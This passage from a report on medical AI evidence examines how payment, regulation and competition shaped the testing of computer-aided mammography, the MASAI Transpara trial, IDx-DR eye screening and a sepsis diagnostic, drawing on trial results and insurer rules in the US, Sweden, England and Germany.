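The last row suggests that the same radiologists did worse with CAD than without it, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so radiologists may have used it more often for difficult mammograms, which would make it look less useful than it was. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study with a different result, in which CAD raised sensitivity with only a small increase in callbacks. Still, a benefit large enough to justify the cost should have been visible among 625,625 mammograms.

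False alarms probably explain why good laboratory results didn't carry over to clinical practice. CAD programs produced an average of one to two false marks per case, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, an optimistic assumption, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. This problem is easy to miss in a laboratory study that includes many cancers. Radiologists can also rely on CAD too much. In an earlier experiment, they were less likely to report certain visible tumors if the software hadn't marked them.

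Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States. Medicare was paying about $7 per mammogram for it, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. MDedge reported in 2015 that Fenton had called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*. By then it had paid the higher rate for about 16 years, 11 of them after Fenton's study.

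The extra fee didn't depend on whether the software found more cancers. A CAD company that ran a rigorous trial would have earned no more per mammogram than one that didn't, and a bad result could have ended the payments for everyone. A monopolist would have had the same incentives, so payment explains this case better than competition does. Public agencies and a charity paid for the research that exposed the problem.

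### The Swedish screening trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, a newer program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Early results showed that screening with Transpara found more cancers with 44% less reading work. Researchers have since finished following the women who took part.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that the trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

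An AI that finds more cancers at screening could still miss dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, and which tend to be more aggressive. The first row below comes from the 2025 analysis, and the other rows are the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

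| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more compared with the standard method. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI screening narrowly passed.

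ScreenPoint has promoted the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial*. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the range includes an increase. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported, because a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance. These results don't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

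Regulators don't seem to have demanded the MASAI trial. Transpara has FDA clearance and a CE mark, but so do competing products that have never been through a similar trial. In January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Swedish government research funds, a cancer charity and a confederation of regional cancer centers paid for MASAI. But Kristina Lång, who led the trial, had worked with a ScreenPoint employee on *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021). This connection is a reason to want another trial by a different group, though a weaker reason than company funding would have been.

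Sweden's public screening program made the trial easier to run. It regularly invites all women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, so the researchers could recruit 106,000 women at ordinary appointments and follow them until the next round. The program also had a practical reason to test the software, because it pays for two readings of every mammogram and has trouble finding enough radiologists. AI could save it a lot of work, but only if the software didn't miss cancers that the health service would later have to treat. American clinics had the opposite incentive with CAD, because they received an extra fee for using it.

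England's experience with the older software supports this explanation. England also has a public screening program with two readers, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomized trial of CAD there. The trial assigned 31,057 women at three centers to two readers, to one reader with CAD, or to both methods. Most of the women had both, so the methods could be compared directly on the same mammograms. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. One reader with CAD called back slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

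The English result is consistent with the American studies. It shows that CAD could replace a second radiologist, whereas American clinics mostly added it to the work of one. Both countries were using the same kind of product, but England, which had a public program, tested the use it was considering, while the United States paid for CAD before finding out whether it helped.

Public programs don't always wait for proof either. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions started introducing AI before the final results came out. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* attributes early adoption in Sweden and Denmark largely to staff shortages, and reports that randomized trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

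MASAI also partly supports companies' complaint that trials are too slow. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and ScreenPoint has released newer versions since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version isn't getting exactly what the trial tested, but researchers could measure the difference without repeating the trial.

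### The first autonomous eye test

IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor looking at the image. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. If the disease is more than mild, the patient should see an eye specialist. IDx, a small Iowa company, developed it for ordinary doctors' offices.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites in the first seven months of 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and specialists at a reading center in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the AI's results.

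Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. After a standard statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded the 85% and 82.5% targets the company had discussed with the FDA. The formal test was easier to pass, because the company only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The plausible range for sensitivity, 82% to 91%, includes values below the 85% target.

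The trial also showed why laboratory results aren't enough. A nearly identical version of the system had missed 3% of cases on stored images, but the system missed about 13% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues expected it to do worse there because beginners took the AI's photographs, and the specialists had better pictures that showed signs of disease the AI's photographs didn't.

IDx paid for the trial, and some of the researchers worked for the company, so the test was not independent. But IDx couldn't adjust its product once results started coming in, because an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the results from IDx until the end. Another firm managed the data and monitored the sites. A developer-funded test with these protections is more convincing than one in which the company can change the alarm threshold afterwards.

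The FDA had strong reasons to demand such a trial. IDx-DR had no predicate and no doctor to catch its mistakes. A patient it wrongly passed as healthy might not have another eye exam for a year. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision, lists the rules the agency wrote for the new category. They require clinical data on accuracy "under anticipated conditions of use", including how much results vary between users and cameras, as well as a training program and a test of whether the training works.

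IDx applied on January 12, 2018, and received De Novo authorization 89 days later, on April 11. The FDA had expedited the review under its program for breakthrough devices, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). Other companies can't count on such a fast review, but the trial itself enrolled all its participants in seven months.

IDx also had more to lose from a bad product than most developers. The manufacturer takes on contractual liability for the system's decisions, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of AI in eye medicine, calls exceptional. In the two-company example, this liability raises the exposure penalty. The FDA's demands and the liability both gave IDx a reason to test, so we can't tell from the trial which mattered more.

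### What the rivals had to do

The authorization made IDx-DR a predicate, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. Rivals could therefore use 510(k), but they still needed clinical data because the FDA required clinical testing for the whole category. The table shows the evidence behind some later systems.

| System | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|
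| EyeArt, a rival cleared in 2020 | Clinical study with 655 participants |
| Updated IDx-DR, cleared in 2021 | No new clinical data; a usability study with untrained operators |
| LumineticsGo, from IDx-DR's maker | Prospective study at 8 primary care sites in 2023 |
| AEYE-DS, another rival | Three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in total |

The figures for EyeArt come from Innolitics. More than 40% of participants in the EyeArt study were patients at eye clinics, so it was a less realistic test of use in primary care than the IDx-DR trial. AEYE's three studies appear in Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Some of the researchers worked for AEYE, and the IDx-DR trial also included company employees among its researchers.

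IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran a new trial for one of its two later products but not the other, although it had at least one rival on the market both times. For the 2021 update, which changed the software's interface, the company referred the FDA to its original trial, according to Innolitics. LumineticsGo was a bigger change because it uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and shows less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial, which the company designed with FDA input. The company's decisions probably depended on how much each product had changed and what evidence the FDA would accept.

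This is some of the best evidence for the legal explanation. More companies entered the market after 2018, and they kept running prospective studies because each of them had to. When a regulator requires a test from every competitor, no company can reach customers sooner by skipping it.

### A sepsis test that went to the FDA

Sepsis tools show a similar contrast. Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA authorization. In April 2024, Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago start-up Prenosis, became the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to receive De Novo authorization from the FDA. It uses blood tests, including markers of inflammation, along with vital signs and other details from the patient's record to place the patient in one of four risk groups.

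Prenosis ran a prospective study of about 3,500 patients at five American hospitals. Its model's AUC was 0.85 in the data used to build it, 0.80 in an internal validation and 0.81 in an external validation with 698 patients. The model did about as well on outside patients as on the developer's held-back data, whereas the first version of Epic's model had done much worse in Michigan. But the company ran the study itself, and accuracy doesn't show that patients recovered more often.

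The FDA required evidence, but Prenosis probably had commercial reasons to provide it too. Many hospitals already had a free sepsis alarm in their record system, so a start-up selling another needed a way to show that its product was better, which FDA authorization provided. If that was part of the motive, competing with a dominant company led Prenosis to test more.

Developers can arrange an outside test without an FDA application, as Duke did for Sepsis Watch at another health system. But Duke is a university that could publish the results as research, while a start-up first has to persuade investors to pay for the study.

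### Can insurers reward evidence?

Insurers can influence testing even when regulators ask for little. In the two-company example, if an insurer paid only for validated products, a company that skipped validation would have no sales. The company would then spend the 10 on testing even if it had no chance of being caught skipping it.

American rules reward evidence inconsistently. Medicare can pay hospitals extra for a new technology during its first few years on the market, but companies normally have to show that it substantially improves care. In 2020 Medicare approved up to $1,040 per patient for software from Viz.ai that finds blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts stroke specialists. But in 2019 Medicare waived the requirement to show an improvement for devices the FDA had designated as breakthroughs. The FDA can give that designation before a company has strong evidence, so the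 exception weakened the incentive to run trials.

After the experience with CAD, the researchers Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee proposed a stricter rule, according to UCLA Health. Medicare would pay for AI only if it improves patients' outcomes, not just its technical performance "in artificial settings". This rule would have stopped the payments for CAD, but it would be very hard for small companies to meet. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and showing an effect on deaths would take longer. Many products could more easily qualify if payment depended on accuracy in ordinary clinics.

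Germany has tried a compromise for health apps that patients use themselves, such as programs for insomnia or back pain. Under a 2019 law, once a federal agency lists an app, doctors can prescribe it and public insurers pay for it. A permanent listing requires a comparative study showing that the app improves patients' health or their care. A company that has only preliminary evidence can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while it runs the study. If the study fails, the agency removes the app.

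German insurers therefore also pay for apps before they are proven to work, but the companies must provide that proof by a deadline. This helps start-ups pay for trials, because they can earn money while they collect the evidence. It can be expensive for insurers, who have had to pay prices largely set by the companies during an app's first year, including for apps that later failed. The scheme produces more evidence, but that evidence usually isn't independent, because the companies run their own studies. It also doesn't cover software that hospitals buy, such as sepsis alarms or programs for reading scans.

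### How common are trials of medical AI?

Trials like those of IDx-DR and Transpara are more common worldwide than the American counts suggest. In *Development Pipeline and Geographic Representation of Trials*, Serra-Burriel, Locher and Vokinger (2023) searched an international registry run by the World Health Organization and found 2,669 clinical trials of AI devices registered between January 2010 and August 2023. Annual registrations rose from one in 2010 to 619 in 2022.

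Very few took place in the United States, even though it has far more trials of medical devices in general than China does.

| Trials held in a single country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 196 (8% of the world total) | 1,095 (45%) |
| All medical devices | 21,323 (19%) | 9,809 (9%) |

American radiology has especially few trials relative to its number of devices. About 78% of the devices on the FDA's December 2025 list were for radiology, but the field accounted for only 31 of the 196 American trials (16%). In China it accounted for 382 of 1,095 (35%). Radiology companies can use stored scans in both countries, so easy access to data can't fully explain the difference. Chinese regulators may ask for more trials, or Chinese hospitals may run more of them for academic reasons. Serra-Burriel and colleagues didn't separate company trials from academic ones, and many of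 the products tested may never go on sale.

A registered trial doesn't guarantee good external validation. Of the trials with a known location, 97% took place in only one country, so few could show whether a product works abroad. But the total number of trials shows that researchers can run many trials of medical AI, so the lack of trials behind American products is unlikely to come from a difficulty specific to testing AI.

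### When competition encourages testing

In the two-company example, competing companies were more careful than a monopolist if buyers preferred validated products. The question is whether real buyers do.

ScreenPoint advertises the MASAI results, so it apparently thinks some buyers care about trial evidence. AEYE published its three studies in a journal, although the FDA only needed to see the data. But both companies had good results to report. A company whose product did badly would gain nothing by publishing, so companies can benefit from advertising good trial results without bad products being exposed.

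Independent comparisons solve that problem if they name the products. The comparison of seven eye-screening algorithms kept the companies' names secret, so no company gained or lost customers because of it. Results from Norway's public screening program are closer to what a buyer needs, because researchers have tested several mammography programs on its stored images and published the results under the products' names. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports an AUC of 0.928 for Transpara, compared with 0.928 and 0.921 for two other commercial programs. A model that researchers built with the Norwegian program's own data reached 0.925.

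These figures come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little. Their similarity suggests that a hospital can choose among these programs on price or convenience without giving up much accuracy. Once several products score about the same on stored images, a company has to show something else to compete, such as better results when radiologists use its software, which would require a prospective study.

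Many buyers don't choose this carefully. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that radiologists feel pressure to use and promote AI before anyone has shown that it helps whole populations. A clinic that advertises AI to patients may gain from having it, however accurate it is. According to RSNA, Lehman has also warned that results from studies using selected mammograms are unlikely to carry over directly to community practices. Buyers who compare only those results would reward companies for the same kind of evidence that made CAD look good.

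The evidence that rivalry improves testing is mostly indirect, because no study in this report followed a market before and after buyers began comparing products by name. A large public buyer could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by keeping a collection of images that no developer has seen, running every product on it before each contract, and publishing all the scores, including those of companies that didn't win the contract.
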